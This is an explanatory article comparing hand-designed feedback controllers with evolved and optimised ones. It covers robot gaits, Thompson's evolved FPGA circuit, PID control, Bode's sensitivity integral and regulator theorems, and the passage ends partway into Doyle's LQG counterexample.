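# Hand-designed versus evolved control: specifying a method or specifying an outcome

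## What is the difference between specifying a method and specifying an outcome?

A controller is the rule or program that turns a machine's sensor readings into motor commands. In a walking robot, it takes in joint angles, foot contact and perhaps body tilt, and sends each motor a command many times a second. Engineers can specify a method by writing down how the machine should act, either step by step or as a fixed control law. They can also specify an outcome by writing down a measure of success and leaving an optimiser, which is any procedure that searches for high-scoring designs, to find behaviour that scores well. Classical control engineering mostly involves specifying methods, while evolutionary robotics, which began in the early 1990s, and reinforcement learning involve specifying outcomes.

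The choice between specifying a method and specifying an outcome matters in large part because of what happens when conditions change. A perturbation is a departure from normal conditions, such as a shove, sensor noise, a weak motor or a lost leg. Robustness is how well a controller maintains its performance over a stated set of perturbations. Brittleness is a large loss of performance after a small departure from the conditions it was designed for.

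### One leg, programmed twice

*Walknet, a bio-inspired controller for hexapod walking* (Schilling, Hoinville and colleagues, 2013) describes a control law, modelled on stick insects, for a leg of a six-legged robot. The leg has a joint that swings it forward and back, a joint that raises and lowers it, and a knee. It is always either in stance, standing on the ground and pushing the body along, or in swing, lifting off and moving to the point where the next stance can start.

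The simplest version of the swing rule uses feedback, meaning that the controller measures the effect of its earlier commands and uses the measurement to choose the next one. Each joint has a target angle, and its motor pushes the joint toward that target. In textbook form the command is u = k(q* − q), where q is the measured angle, q* the target and k a number that sets how hard the motor reacts. An extra link from the forward-swinging joint to the lifting joint makes the leg rise as it comes forward. Anyone who reads the rule can predict roughly what the leg will do and see where the rule fails. Because lifting depends on that link, the rule does not work directly for walking backward, and later versions of Walknet replaced the link with a mechanism inside the lifting joint's own controller.

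To specify an outcome for the same leg instead, the engineer connects sensors to motors through a network of adjustable numbers and chooses one measure of success, such as the distance the robot covers in twenty seconds. The score doesn't directly reward lifting a foot, but dragging one reduces the distance, so controllers that lift it will tend to score higher. A controller that lunges forward and falls will also outscore one that walks cautiously if the lunge covers more ground.

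The objective is the measure of success, called fitness in evolution and reward in reinforcement learning. It leaves the method open, so the optimiser may produce details that nobody specified. Floreano and Keller, in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (2010), describe small round robots that evolved to drive through a looping maze without collisions. The robots had six distance sensors on one side and two on the other, and the fitness function did not specify which way to drive. The best robots in every population drove with the six-sensor side in front. They also settled at about half their top speed, because their sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds and a faster robot hit walls before it could detect them.

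A practical reason to specify an outcome is that correcting a motor command directly requires knowing the right command. Nelson (2003) points out in *Competitive Relative Performance and Fitness Selection for Evolutionary Robotics* that the error signal needed for such corrections is generally missing for complex behaviour, because the designer knows the task but not the mapping from sensors to motors that would accomplish it.

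### How an optimiser finds a controller

Artificial evolution repeatedly varies, tests and selects candidate solutions. In *Autonomous Evolution of Dynamic Gaits With Two Quadruped Robots*, Hornby, Takamura and colleagues (2005) ran this process on board a prototype of AIBO, Sony's robot dog. A formula built from sines and cosines moved the legs, and evolution searched for 20 numbers in the formula.

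1. The algorithm began with 30 random sets of numbers, discarding any set that made the robot fall over.
2. To test a set, the robot ran towards a coloured strip for seven seconds and measured its own progress. The score was speed multiplied by straightness, with zero for a fall, averaged over three trials.
3. The algorithm then picked two or three sets and compared their scores. The better ones became parents. Their offspring was either a copy with a few numbers slightly changed or a mixture of two parents, and it took the place of the worst set in the comparison.
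4. The loop went back to testing.

After 330 evaluations of about two minutes each, the best pacing gait covered 10.2 metres a minute, compared with 6 for the laboratory's fastest hand-designed gait. The algorithm used only the gaits' scores, so it required no explanation of why one gait was faster than another.

That is also its limit, because a trait that barely changes the score hardly improves a candidate's chance of being kept by the optimiser, and so is under hardly any selection pressure. Late in the AIBO runs, the robot often turned slightly while switching gaits, before the trial had properly begun, and this spoiled its straightness score. Differences among the top gaits were then mostly due to luck, and the population stopped improving.

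Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a single controller, called a policy. At each time step the controller receives sensor readings and issues a command, with some randomness so that it tries different things. The robot or simulator returns new readings and a reward, a number that might be the distance gained in that step minus a penalty for wobbling. After many steps the algorithm changes the controller's numbers so that commands followed by more reward than expected become more likely and those followed by less become less likely, and the robot tries again. Evolved and learned controllers are both produced by trying to raise a score, but evolution as run on AIBO gives one score to a whole trial, whereas reinforcement learning can use what happened during the trial to work out which commands helped.

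### What the optimiser maximises and what the user wants

Write θ for a controller, meaning all the numbers that the optimiser can change. Write c for one set of conditions (a floor, a load, a starting position, the strength of each motor) and R(θ, c) for the score of controller θ under them. Training draws its conditions from some collection D, and the optimiser maximises the expected score:

J(θ) = E[R(θ, c)], with c drawn from D.

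The user cares about the same expectation with c drawn from D', the conditions of deployment, but neither loop refers to D'. This is harmless if D and D' match, but if they differ, the optimiser may select a controller that the user would reject.

In *Evolution and Analysis of Dynamical Neural Networks for Agents*, Gallagher and Beer evolved a simulated agent to slide sideways and catch a falling object. The agent lost its sight as soon as it moved, so it had to remember where the object was heading. During evolution, they scored each candidate by the average squared distance by which it missed from six starting positions. Two agents learned the task reasonably well. One scored 165 on the six training positions and 238 on 2,000 random ones, while the other scored 223 in training and 139 on the random positions. Ranking them by training error, J(θ), therefore picks the agent that did worse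 on the random positions. That agent seems to have memorised several training positions and could not interpolate between them.

Robustness can now be defined exactly in two ways. Let D' include the perturbations of interest. Average-case robustness is the expected score over D', and worst-case robustness is the lowest score R(θ, c) under any condition c that D' allows. A robot that walks 10 metres on nine floors and falls at once on the tenth has an average of 9 metres and a worst case of zero. A robot that walks 7 metres on all ten floors has an average and a worst case of 7 metres. Which robot is more robust depends on whether the user can tolerate a fall.

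An optimiser can aim at average or worst-case performance. The AIBO team averaged three trials. In *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*, Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993) tested each simulated robot eight times from random starting positions and used the lowest score as its fitness, because the average or the best could be deceptively high. But this was still the worst of eight trials in a single arena, and a different arena would have been a different D'.

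The reality gap is the loss of performance when a controller trained in simulation is deployed on a physical robot. Engineers often try to narrow it with domain randomisation, which randomly varies the simulator's physics, sensors and disturbances during training.

### The range between the two ends

Few real controllers are specified purely by method or purely by outcome. The engineer Marc Raibert's hopping machines, which balanced and ran on one springy leg, were specified mostly by method. *Experiments in Balance With a 2D One-Legged Hopping Machine* describes control in three separate parts, for hopping height, forward speed and body angle, and people wrote the rules for all three.

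For the AIBO gaits, a person wrote the formula and an optimiser set its numbers, which is a step from specifying a method towards specifying an outcome. Walknet partly fits this description too, because its designers set its network weights either by hand or by learning off-line from insect data. Engineers go further towards specifying an outcome when they write whole behaviours by hand and use a search to find a way to combine them.

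Optimal control is harder to classify because it specifies an outcome but relies heavily on a human understanding of the mechanics. The engineer writes an objective and a physical model of the machine, and a computation finds the commands that score best according to the model. *A Closed-Loop Optimal Control Approach for Online Control* uses this approach for a one-legged hopper, with height and speed as the quantities to track. Model predictive control (MPC), the most common version on legged robots, repeatedly plans a short way ahead with a hand-made model and carries out the first step of each plan.

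The far end is a neural network trained end to end, with no hand-written stages between raw sensor readings and motor commands. Cliff and colleagues went almost that far in 1993 by evolving the network's wiring and even the angles at which the robot's two light sensors pointed.

Human knowledge still enters in three places when people specify an outcome. The first is the structure of the controller. The AIBO formula could produce only cyclic leg movements, and the team based the starting ranges for its parameters on their experience of making gaits by hand. Gallagher and Beer built a network with mirror symmetry, so they only needed to test it with objects on one side.

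Another is the objective. *Central pattern generators evolved for real-time adaptation to rhythmic stimuli* (2022) notes that evolution has a reputation for being hands-off but requires careful work on fitness functions, because the qualities a designer wants often trade off against each other and somebody has to weight them. The paper instead keeps the measures separate, evolves a range of controllers with different trade-offs, and lets a person choose among them afterwards. The weights can have unexpected effects. In *Hierarchical Control for Bipedal Locomotion using Central Pattern Generators and Neural Networks* (2019), a two-legged robot learned from a reward that combined forward distance with penalties for drifting sideways and turning. The versions that put less weight on distance kept straighter, as one would expect, but also made the largest gains in distance.

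The test conditions are the third place, and the easiest to overlook. Working with a prototype robot, Hornby and colleagues found that gaits evolved on smooth carpet often behaved quite differently on another surface, or on another robot of the same model. They then ran evolution on its successor, the first AIBO sold to the public, three times on plain carpet and three times on carpet with plastic rods laid across it. The two sets of runs differed only in the floor. On the rods, robots with low-stepping gaits caught a foot and fell, so high-stepping gaits took over. Nothing favoured high steps on the plain carpet. The team had put into D their guess about what sort of floor would produce a sturdier gait.

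### The early case for evolution

Floreano and Keller trace the idea of evolving machines to Alan Turing, who suggested in the 1950s that adaptive, intelligent machines would be too difficult for a human designer to conceive and that mutation and selective reproduction might produce them instead. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992) made this an engineering argument in *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*.

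The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks built robot control from complete simple behaviours, each wired from sensor to motor, rather than dividing it into perception, planning and action. He debugged these behaviours, then added others on top that could suppress or inhibit the ones below. Harvey and colleagues admired this method but objected that a designer cannot foresee how all the parts will interact, whether directly or through the robot's effects on the world. The difficulty grows with the number of possible interactions, which rises much faster than the number of parts. Five modules form 10 pairs and twenty form 190, not counting interactions among three or more. Past some point the designer faces either an intractable planning problem or a creative leap that no one can turn into a procedure. But if someone can score the behaviour, evolution can search for it without assumptions about how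 to produce it, or even about whether the controller should have modules. Natural evolution shows that this approach can work, given enough resources.

The experiments behind the argument were modest. In the 1993 work, a simulated robot had to reach the middle of an empty round room with black walls and stay there, and it was scored only on its closeness to the centre over time. The best controller that Cliff and colleagues analysed navigated by vision alone, and a unit that began as a touch-sensor input had become part of its visual circuit. Another controller worked in a wide range of round arenas although it had evolved in just one. But in a typical batch of eight populations, three to five improved only moderately on their random starting point. Experiments in an empty room also cannot test a claim about what happens as complexity grows. They show that evolution can find a controller,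 but not that people could not have designed one.

A good decomposition, however, may keep hand design manageable. The number of pairs of parts is a problem only if most parts affect each other. Raibert's three parts interacted little enough that simple rules for each let the machine run at a chosen speed and leap over obstacles. *Experiments in Balance With a 3D One-Legged Hopping Machine* reports that the same division also worked for a machine that balanced on an open floor. Walknet, which has a separate controller for each of six legs and a handful of coordination rules between neighbouring legs, reproduces walking over uneven ground and after the loss of a leg.

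Controlling height, speed and posture separately has a drawback, because they affect one another in a hopping machine. According to *A Closed-Loop Optimal Control Approach for Online Control*, a later controller that treated height and speed together tracked both better than a modified version of Raibert's separate rules, and it did not need their tedious tuning. People designed that controller too, using a simplified model of the leg's mechanics. Cliff and colleagues did not rule out manual design entirely. They predicted that it would become inadequate as robots took on more sophisticated behaviour. Whether it does depends on whether engineers keep finding divisions as convenient as Raibert's.

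## How does a hand-designed controller resist disturbances it has no knowledge of?

A car's cruise control measures only the car's speed. It has no sensor for the slope of the road or the strength of the wind, yet it holds the car close to the chosen speed. A hill, a headwind and extra passengers all change the speed, and the controller responds to that change whatever caused it. An engineer can therefore write a fixed rule without listing the disturbances it will meet.

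### A worked example

Let x be the amount by which the car exceeds the chosen speed. A simple equation for how x changes is

dx/dt = −ax + u + d.

Here −ax is the extra drag on a faster car, d is the pull of the slope (positive downhill) and u is the controller's command to the engine. The simplest feedback rule, of the same kind as Walknet's swing rule, is u = −Kx, where the gain K sets how strongly the controller reacts. The speed settles when dx/dt = 0, which gives a steady error of d/(a + K). The table shows this error for d = 10, using made-up round numbers.

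| Gain K | Steady error, a = 1 | Steady error, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no control) | 10 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 99 | 0.1 | 0.099 |

Neither a nor d appears in the rule u = −Kx. With a = 1 and K = 99, the car speeds up until the growing command settles at −9.9, which cancels nearly all of the slope's pull, though the controller never measures the slope. Doubling a halves the error without control but changes it by only about 1 per cent at K = 99. So the designer can be badly wrong about the car and know nothing about the road, and the error will still be small. Deviations also die away at the rate a + K, 100 times the uncontrolled rate.

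The alternative to feedback is to measure the slope and calculate the command that cancels it. If the measured slope of 10 is correct, a command of −10 prevents any error. But if the slope is really 12, the same command leaves an error of 2, compared with 0.12 under feedback at K = 99.

The cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, preferred measuring causes. They called correction by error "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation", because an error has to occur before the regulator can respond to it. Their example is a cow in an icy wind. A centre in its brain triggers more heat production when the blood cools, but the skin senses the cold first and normally triggers the response before the blood cools. This is an advantage when the animal can sense the cause, but each further cause needs its own sensor and an accurate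 rule for its effect, whereas a feedback loop responds to any cause that affects the variable it measures.

The controller's accuracy depends on that measurement. If the speedometer reads 1 too high, the rule becomes u = −K(x + 1), and at K = 99 the car settles 0.89 below the chosen speed. A higher gain makes the car follow the faulty reading more closely. A candle that warms a thermostat by five degrees leaves the room about five degrees too cold. The textbook *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) lists unwanted sensor noise and the risk of instability as the two main drawbacks of feedback.

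### Proportional, integral and derivative terms

The rule u = −Kx always leaves some error, because its command is proportional to the error and would vanish along with it. An integral term fixes this by adding up past errors:

u = −Kx − K_I ∫x dt.

While the car is too fast, the integral grows and the command strengthens. The integral can stop changing only when x = 0, and by then it supplies the whole −10 needed to cancel the slope. Åström (2020) shows in *Feedback Fundamentals* that if a loop with integral action is stable, the error at equilibrium must be zero, whether the system is linear or nonlinear. Stability is not guaranteed, because too much integral gain causes oscillation on most machines.

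A third term, the derivative, responds to how fast the error is changing and damps the motion. With the proportional and integral terms, it makes a PID controller. The designer chooses what to measure, what to command and a gain for each term. Åström and Murray describe PID as by far the most common design technique in control. On at least one robot, however, an evolved controller has outperformed a PID controller.

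### Archy, a robot made of feedback loops

A walking robot has many joints that affect one another, whereas a car's speed is a single number. Kennaway's *Control of a multi-legged robot based on hierarchical PCT* (1999) describes a simulated six-legged robot called Archy, shaped roughly like a stick insect and built to find out how well simple loops could control such a machine. PCT is perceptual control theory, William Powers's account of behaviour as the control of perceptions.

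Each of Archy's legs has a shoulder that moves up and down and from side to side, and an elbow that opens and closes. That makes 18 joint movements, each with its own PID controller. The controller measures how fast the joint is turning and applies a torque to bring it closer to a requested rate. With only these controllers running and every requested rate set to zero, Archy sinks slowly to the ground.

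Six more PID controllers regulate the body's height, its forward and sideways position relative to the feet, its heading, its pitch (nose up or down) and its roll. They set the requested rates for the 18 joints rather than driving the motors directly. A fixed table called the linkage matrix, whose entries are all 1, 0 or −1, converts their outputs into these rates.

If something presses down on the robot, its measured height drops below the target, so the height controller's output rises. The matrix multiplies that output by −1 for the six up-and-down shoulder joints, by 1 for the six elbows and by 0 for the sideways shoulder joints. The shoulders swing down, the elbows open and the legs push the body back up. The controller does this without calculating the size of the force or a posture that would resist it.

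Most joints receive signals from several of the six body controllers at once. A front elbow receives them from five, so a correction to the roll can disturb the height. Harvey and colleagues thought human designers would be unable to handle this sort of interaction. In Kennaway's design, each body controller corrects the side effects of the others as it would any other disturbance, and Kennaway did not try to predict them. This weakens the argument based on the number of interactions, at least for parts that are themselves feedback loops, because the designer only has to keep the side effects small enough for each loop to overcome.

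Kennaway guessed the gains from physical intuition and then adjusted them by trial and error. The integral gains are zero by default, so by the arithmetic above a steady push must shift the body a little, but the shift was too small to notice. When Kennaway applied random or oscillating forces and torques, Archy appeared motionless, and only a display of the forces showed the legs pushing back. Switching off the height controller during a downward push made Archy drop at once, and switching it on again brought the body back to its former height. With some legs disabled, Archy still controlled its position and orientation, though less well, as long as it had enough legs to balance on. Versions with four, eight and ten legs also worked well.

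Walking adds very little to this. A fixed program raises the front pair of legs, swings them forward and lowers them, then does the same with the middle pair and the rear pair. Moving the feet forward moves the centre of the footprint forward, which leaves the body behind the position that the forward controller maintains. That controller then swings all the legs backward, which carries the body forward. The program uses no information about the ground, and Archy drifts off course on uneven terrain. To correct the drift, Kennaway added a landmark and two more controllers, which sense its direction and distance and switch Archy between walking, turning and stopping. Archy then walked up and down a short staircase to reach a landmark on the far side. It did not detect the stairs and only had to lift its feet high enough to clear the steps.

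These results show what the architecture can do in principle, but they are weak evidence about a physical robot. Archy existed only in a simulation where its feet moved to their new positions instantaneously and its legs had no mass, which removes much of what makes walking difficult. The controller did not adapt its gains. Kennaway reports no force sizes or failure rates, so readers cannot calculate from the paper how robust Archy was over a stated set of perturbations. Kennaway thought Archy's tolerance of gross disturbances in simulation made success on hardware likely, but wrote that only a physical robot could settle the matter.

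### Does the controller need a model?

Kennaway stressed that Archy has no model of its surroundings or of itself and does no planning. Kennaway later argued more generally, with thermostats and cruise controls as the main examples, that a controller can hold a variable steady without a model of what it controls, information about the disturbances, or any prediction. By a model, Kennaway means mathematics whose quantities stand for properties of some other thing and whose equations correspond to the physical relations among those properties. Controllers may contain models, as MPC does, but control does not require one.

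The designer does need a model. Whoever builds a thermostat has to know that the heater warms the room and provide one strong enough for the climate. In Kennaway's view, this knowledge explains why the device exists but is not part of how it works. Kennaway conceded one small exception for robots like Archy, which use their limb lengths to calculate where their feet are.

Readers objected that the controller has an implicit model. Some argued that its settings store the results of its designer's reasoning, so the designer's model still shapes its behavior. Others proposed that a controller has a model whenever its state carries information about its surroundings, which would mean that a thermostat has a model of the temperature. A mathematical objection was that, for a linear machine with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, an ideal controller that reasons with probabilities gives the same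 commands as a suitable linear control law. If the two behave identically, it seems arbitrary to say that only one has a model.

Kennaway replied that a thermometer also carries information about the temperature but controls nothing, so this loose sense of "model" does not explain why a thermostat works, whereas the rule for switching the heater does.

Kennaway has the better case about what the device contains. The rule u = −99x holds a single number, which works for both a = 1 and a = 2, so no one could work out from it which car it controls. The mathematical objection has the same problem, because one linear control law can be optimal for several different machines, each with its own noise and cost function. But the objectors are right that the rule rests on assumptions, and listing them helps an engineer find out why a controller malfunctions. The rule assumes that a positive command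 speeds the car up. If someone wires the engine backwards, the equation becomes dx/dt = (K − a)x + d and the error grows without limit. Archy's linkage matrix is a table of such assumptions, in which each 1 or −1 records which way a joint moves the body. These assumptions concern directions and rough sizes, and they stay true when masses, loads and slopes change, whereas a command calculated from an exact mass is wrong once the mass changes.

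### The Conant-Ashby theorem

Conant and Ashby seem to contradict Kennaway in their title, and they back it with a proof. Their theorem concerns a system that produces events S with fixed probabilities, a regulator that answers each event with an action R, and an outcome Z that depends only on the event and the action. They count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

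is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are.

Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to an event s with action r₁ and sometimes with r₂, and these lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability toward the likelier of the two outcomes would make the outcome distribution more uneven and lower its entropy, so the regulator is not optimal. In an optimal regulator, every action used for s leads to the same outcome, so the regulator can always use just one of them. The simplest optimal regulator is therefore a function from events to actions, R = h(S).

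In the theorem, "model" means only such a function. If S is the measured error, u = −Kx already counts as a model. A regulator that always does the same thing also counts, wherever that is optimal. Conant and Ashby accept that some optimal regulators are not models, and call these unnecessarily complex. They also measure success oddly, by low entropy, so a room that stays at exactly 50 degrees has zero entropy and counts as perfectly regulated. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) calls the original paper's title and summary extremely misleading, because the claim is false if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables and structure. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a thermostat to contain equations of motion.

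Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, proved a result that covers every good regulator, using a different idea of what a model is. They start with a set of joint states of the controller and its environment from which the pair never leaves the acceptable region. For each state of the controller, an observer can list the environment states paired with it in this set and call that list the controller's "belief". These beliefs update consistently as the controller receives readings. The construction works even for a doorstop, which has only one state and so one belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the device, and they reject the advice that a designer must begin by building a model.

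Integral control is a harder case for Kennaway. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) review results in control theory showing that, under certain assumptions, a controller that fully counteracts a class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever generates them. They find one of those assumptions difficult to justify. The disturbance d from a steady slope obeys dd/dt = 0. Once the error is zero, the integral term obeys the same equation, and its value is equal and opposite to d. That looks like a tiny model, even in Kennaway's sense. It represents only a constant push, so an error returns if the slope keeps rising and falling. Archy's integral gains are zero, so it doesn't have even this model.

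### Delay, weak motors and the wrong variable

The table suggests that a designer should simply raise K. Delay is one reason why this fails. If a measurement takes a time τ to affect the motor, the controller corrects an error that has already changed. Leaving out drag and the slope, the equation becomes

dx/dt = −Kx(t − τ).

At the limit of stability, the loop oscillates without growing or dying away. Substituting x = e^(iωt) gives iω = −Ke^(−iωτ), which requires cos ωτ = 0 and ω = K sin ωτ. The first solution is ωτ = π/2 with ω = K. The loop is therefore stable only while Kτ is below π/2, a condition that *Delay equations in biology* derives from a theorem by Hayes. With a delay of 50 milliseconds, K must stay below about 31 for the loop to be stable. At that limit the robot swings back and forth five times a second, and each correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late.

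In the car example, this rules out K = 99. Even at K = 31 the steady error is 0.31 instead of 0.1, and a sensible designer would stay well below the limit. *Control Theory Tutorial* (Frank, 2018) simulates the same kind of loop with a gain of 5, for which the critical delay is 0.314 seconds. With no delay, the system moves smoothly to its target. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, it overshoots and oscillates before settling, and with a delay of 0.33 seconds, the oscillations grow.

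Delay is most harmful in balancing machines, because they start to fall before the controller responds. A short stick balanced on a fingertip falls faster than a long one. Åström estimates that a person with a neural lag of 0.07 seconds needs a stick longer than about half a metre, while a camera system with a delay of 0.02 seconds could reliably balance one just over 4 centimetres long.

Motors also have limits. If the engine in the car example can supply at most 8 units of braking, a slope of 10 leaves an error of 2 however high the gain. An integral term makes this worse because it keeps growing while the motor is at its limit and then takes time to unwind, so the car overshoots. The consequences are more serious on an unstable machine. If +x replaces −ax, deviations grow on their own, and once x + d exceeds 8, even the strongest command cannot stop the growth.

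In the lecture *Respect the Unstable*, the control engineer Stein (2003) makes the same point about aircraft, that an unstable machine with limited motors is stable only for small enough disturbances. Limits on how fast a control surface can move have a similar effect. A simulation of the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, showed how brittle a hand-designed controller can be. The aircraft responded in an orderly way to small commands, but a slightly larger command pushed the surfaces to their speed limit and the aircraft diverged. Stein cites media reports that blamed a similar problem for the crash of a Gripen fighter prototype in 1989.

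Feedback can also work perfectly on the wrong variable. In an early version of Archy, Kennaway measured pitch and roll against gravity, which kept the body level. A robot of that shape cannot climb stairs with a level body, so changing the gains to control pitch better could not have helped. Kennaway redefined pitch and roll relative to a plane fitted through the feet, and the body then tilted with the staircase. A person had to notice that "level" was the wrong goal, much as a person has to notice a badly chosen objective when an optimiser does the tuning.

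### Bode's integral

Even with strong motors and the right variable, feedback usually reduces some disturbances at the cost of increasing others. The engineer Hendrik Bode found the exact terms of this trade. Let L be the combined response of controller and machine around the loop, and define the sensitivity S = 1/(1 + L). At each frequency ω, the size of S is the effect of a disturbance with feedback divided by its effect without. A value of 0.1 means that feedback removes nine-tenths of the disturbance, and a value of 2 means that feedback doubles it. Bode's integral is

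∫₀^∞ ln|S(iω)| dω = π Σ Re(pₖ),

where the pₖ are the unstable poles of L, whose real parts are the rates at which parts of the system diverge when nothing corrects them.

For a system with no unstable poles, the integral of ln|S| over all frequencies is zero. If feedback suppresses disturbances at some frequencies (ln|S| below zero), it must therefore amplify them at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed raises another. If the system has unstable poles, the integral is positive, so amplification must outweigh suppression.

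Grauer, in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, states the formula for linear systems that do not change over time and have one input and one output. The closed loop must be stable, and L must fall off at high frequencies at least as fast as 1/ω². The car example does not meet the last condition, because its L falls only as 1/ω. Åström gives a more general formula with an extra term, which equals −πK/2 for the car. This term is why feedback could reduce disturbances to the car at every frequency. This is rarely possible in real machines. Chen notes in *2 principles of feedback design* that a motor typically takes a force as its input and produces a position or velocity, so the response of a mechanical system is already small at high frequencies. Lags in sensors and motors reduce it further.

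This limit was a serious problem for the X-29, an aircraft that diverged at a rate of about 6 per second in some flight conditions below the speed of sound. Stein assumed that its hardware responded predictably only up to 40 radians per second, and that the pilot needed good control up to 3. Bode's integral then implies that the controller must amplify disturbances at some frequencies by a factor of at least exp((6π + 3)/40), or about 1.7. Several teams used advanced design software, but none produced a controller that met the usual military safety margins, and the aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed the specification. Grauer, at NASA, later confirmed Stein's general conclusions but disputed the reasons for the figure of 40. In detailed models of the aircraft and its controllers, the peak amplification was 1.3 where the aircraft diverged at 1.5 per second, and between 2.0 and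 2.7 where it diverged at about 5.

Stein writes that the trade-off "applies to every controller, no matter how it was designed". Within the theorem's conditions, that includes linear controllers whose gains come from evolution or reinforcement learning. The theorem does not strictly cover neural networks, which are nonlinear, but a smooth network behaves almost like a linear controller for small disturbances around a steady posture, so much the same limit applies. Optimisation can still change which frequencies the controller amplifies, and the score determines which ones. If the tests contain only slow pushes, amplifying fast ones does not lower the score.

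## Why do optimised designs often fail outside their test conditions?

Suppose an optimiser searches for a cruise control rule and tests every candidate on the same hill, where the slope pulls with d = 10. The score is the steady error in speed. The feedback rule u = −99x leaves a small error there, while a constant command of −10 cancels the slope exactly and scores better. On a flat road, with a = 1, the constant command holds the car 10 below the chosen speed, while the feedback rule leaves no error.

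The constant command fails because it depends on a condition that happened to hold in every test. Optimised designs can also fail by satisfying the stated objective in an unwanted way. An engineer can usually tell these failures apart by measuring the same objective under the conditions of use. If the score drops, the design depended on its test conditions and the tests need to change. If the score stays high but the behaviour is useless, the objective is wrong, and testing under more conditions will not help.

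### A circuit evolved on one chip

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip made of small logic cells. A string of bits loaded from a computer sets what each cell does and how the cells connect. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson describes evolving such strings on a real chip in the mid-1990s.

The circuit had to distinguish two tones, square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the waves would have made this easy, but Thompson supplied only a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's cells, with no clock and no parts outside the chip. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the waves repeat.

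A string of 1,800 bits described each circuit, and evolution began with 50 random strings. To test one, a computer loaded it onto the chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 were offspring of parents chosen by rank, with an average of 2.7 mutations each. Each test took about five seconds, and the whole run took two to three weeks.

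No circuit in the first generation could do the task. By generation 220 the best one mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope apart from rare spikes, which disappeared by about generation 4,100. Thompson continued the run to generation 5,000 and analysed the best circuit.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values, one cell after another, and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary. A few of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet fixing one of them severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggested that these cells acted through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. Later measurements showed that they sit beside wires carrying signals whose timing is critical, but nobody has fully explained how the circuit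 measures time. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips could tell the tones apart.

During evolution the chip's case was at about 31 °C, give or take 5 degrees, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0 °C and cooled it to 23.5 °C. When the chip was hot, the output for the 10 kHz tone occasionally dropped briefly to 0 volts. When it was cold, the output for the 1 kHz tone jumped briefly to 5 volts. The circuit's only time reference is the speed of its own components, which varies with temperature, so heating or cooling shifts the frequency at which the output switches.

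The best circuit's performance also depended on its position on the chip. Its score fell by about 7 per cent when Thompson loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. Another member of the population scored within 0.1 per cent of perfect in the new corner, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The best circuit also did worse on another chip of the same model.

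The evolved circuit tolerated a 10-degree temperature range and got gradually worse outside it. An ordinary digital circuit usually behaves the same at every temperature until it approaches its limit, where it fails abruptly. Retellings have exaggerated the evolved circuit's sensitivity. For example, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) write in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory.

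Ordinary circuits tolerate small physical differences because their designers give up some of what the silicon can do. Thompson explains that nobody could design a circuit on paper using equations for every interaction between pieces of metal and silicon, so designers divide it into parts and restrict how the parts affect each other. One such restriction is a clock, which makes the circuit use each cell's output only at fixed instants, after the cell has settled at 0 or 1, so it doesn't matter if one cell is slightly slower than another.

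Hand-designed circuits that work without a clock are also sensitive to the chip they run on. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded one hand-made oscillator onto four modern chips of the same model under typical indoor conditions. It ran at frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6 per cent. Much of the sensitivity of Thompson's evolved circuit therefore comes from working without a clock. Evolution added to that sensitivity by using any effect that raised the score on the test chip, including effects that a designer would have ruled out. To reduce it, Thompson proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips held at different temperatures.

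Research of this kind nearly stopped when the manufacturer discontinued the chip, because makers of later FPGAs kept the meaning of their configuration bits secret. After outsiders decoded one modern chip, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) repeated the experiment and again produced a circuit that told tones apart. Whitley and colleagues evolved a simpler circuit, an oscillator, that hit its target frequency in a one-second test but missed it by as much as 100 Hz when they sampled it for longer.

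### An optimal controller with almost no margin

A controller that engineers calculate exactly, with no random search, can be far more fragile than Thompson's evolved design. His result may therefore not be due to evolution's method of trying random changes and keeping whatever works.

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is a form of optimal control in which the model is linear, the objective penalises squared errors and squared commands, and the solution is a fixed set of feedback gains. An LQR controller needs measurements of the full state, meaning every variable in the equations. With those measurements, it has guaranteed safety margins. A machine with one motor remains stable if the motor's strength is more than half the modelled value, with no upper limit. It also tolerates an extra lag of up to 60 degrees, a sixth of a cycle.

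Few machines have sensors for every variable the controller needs. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator therefore adds a Kalman filter to the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). The filter runs a model alongside the machine to estimate these variables, and corrects the estimates whenever the predicted and actual sensor readings differ. The controller then applies the LQR gains to the estimates. If the model's equations are right and the noise is Gaussian with the assumed strength, this combination minimises the expected value of the quadratic objective.

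It was natural to hope that LQG also had guaranteed margins. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, settled the question with a counterexample and a three-word abstract: "There are none." The example is a machine with two variables and one sensor:

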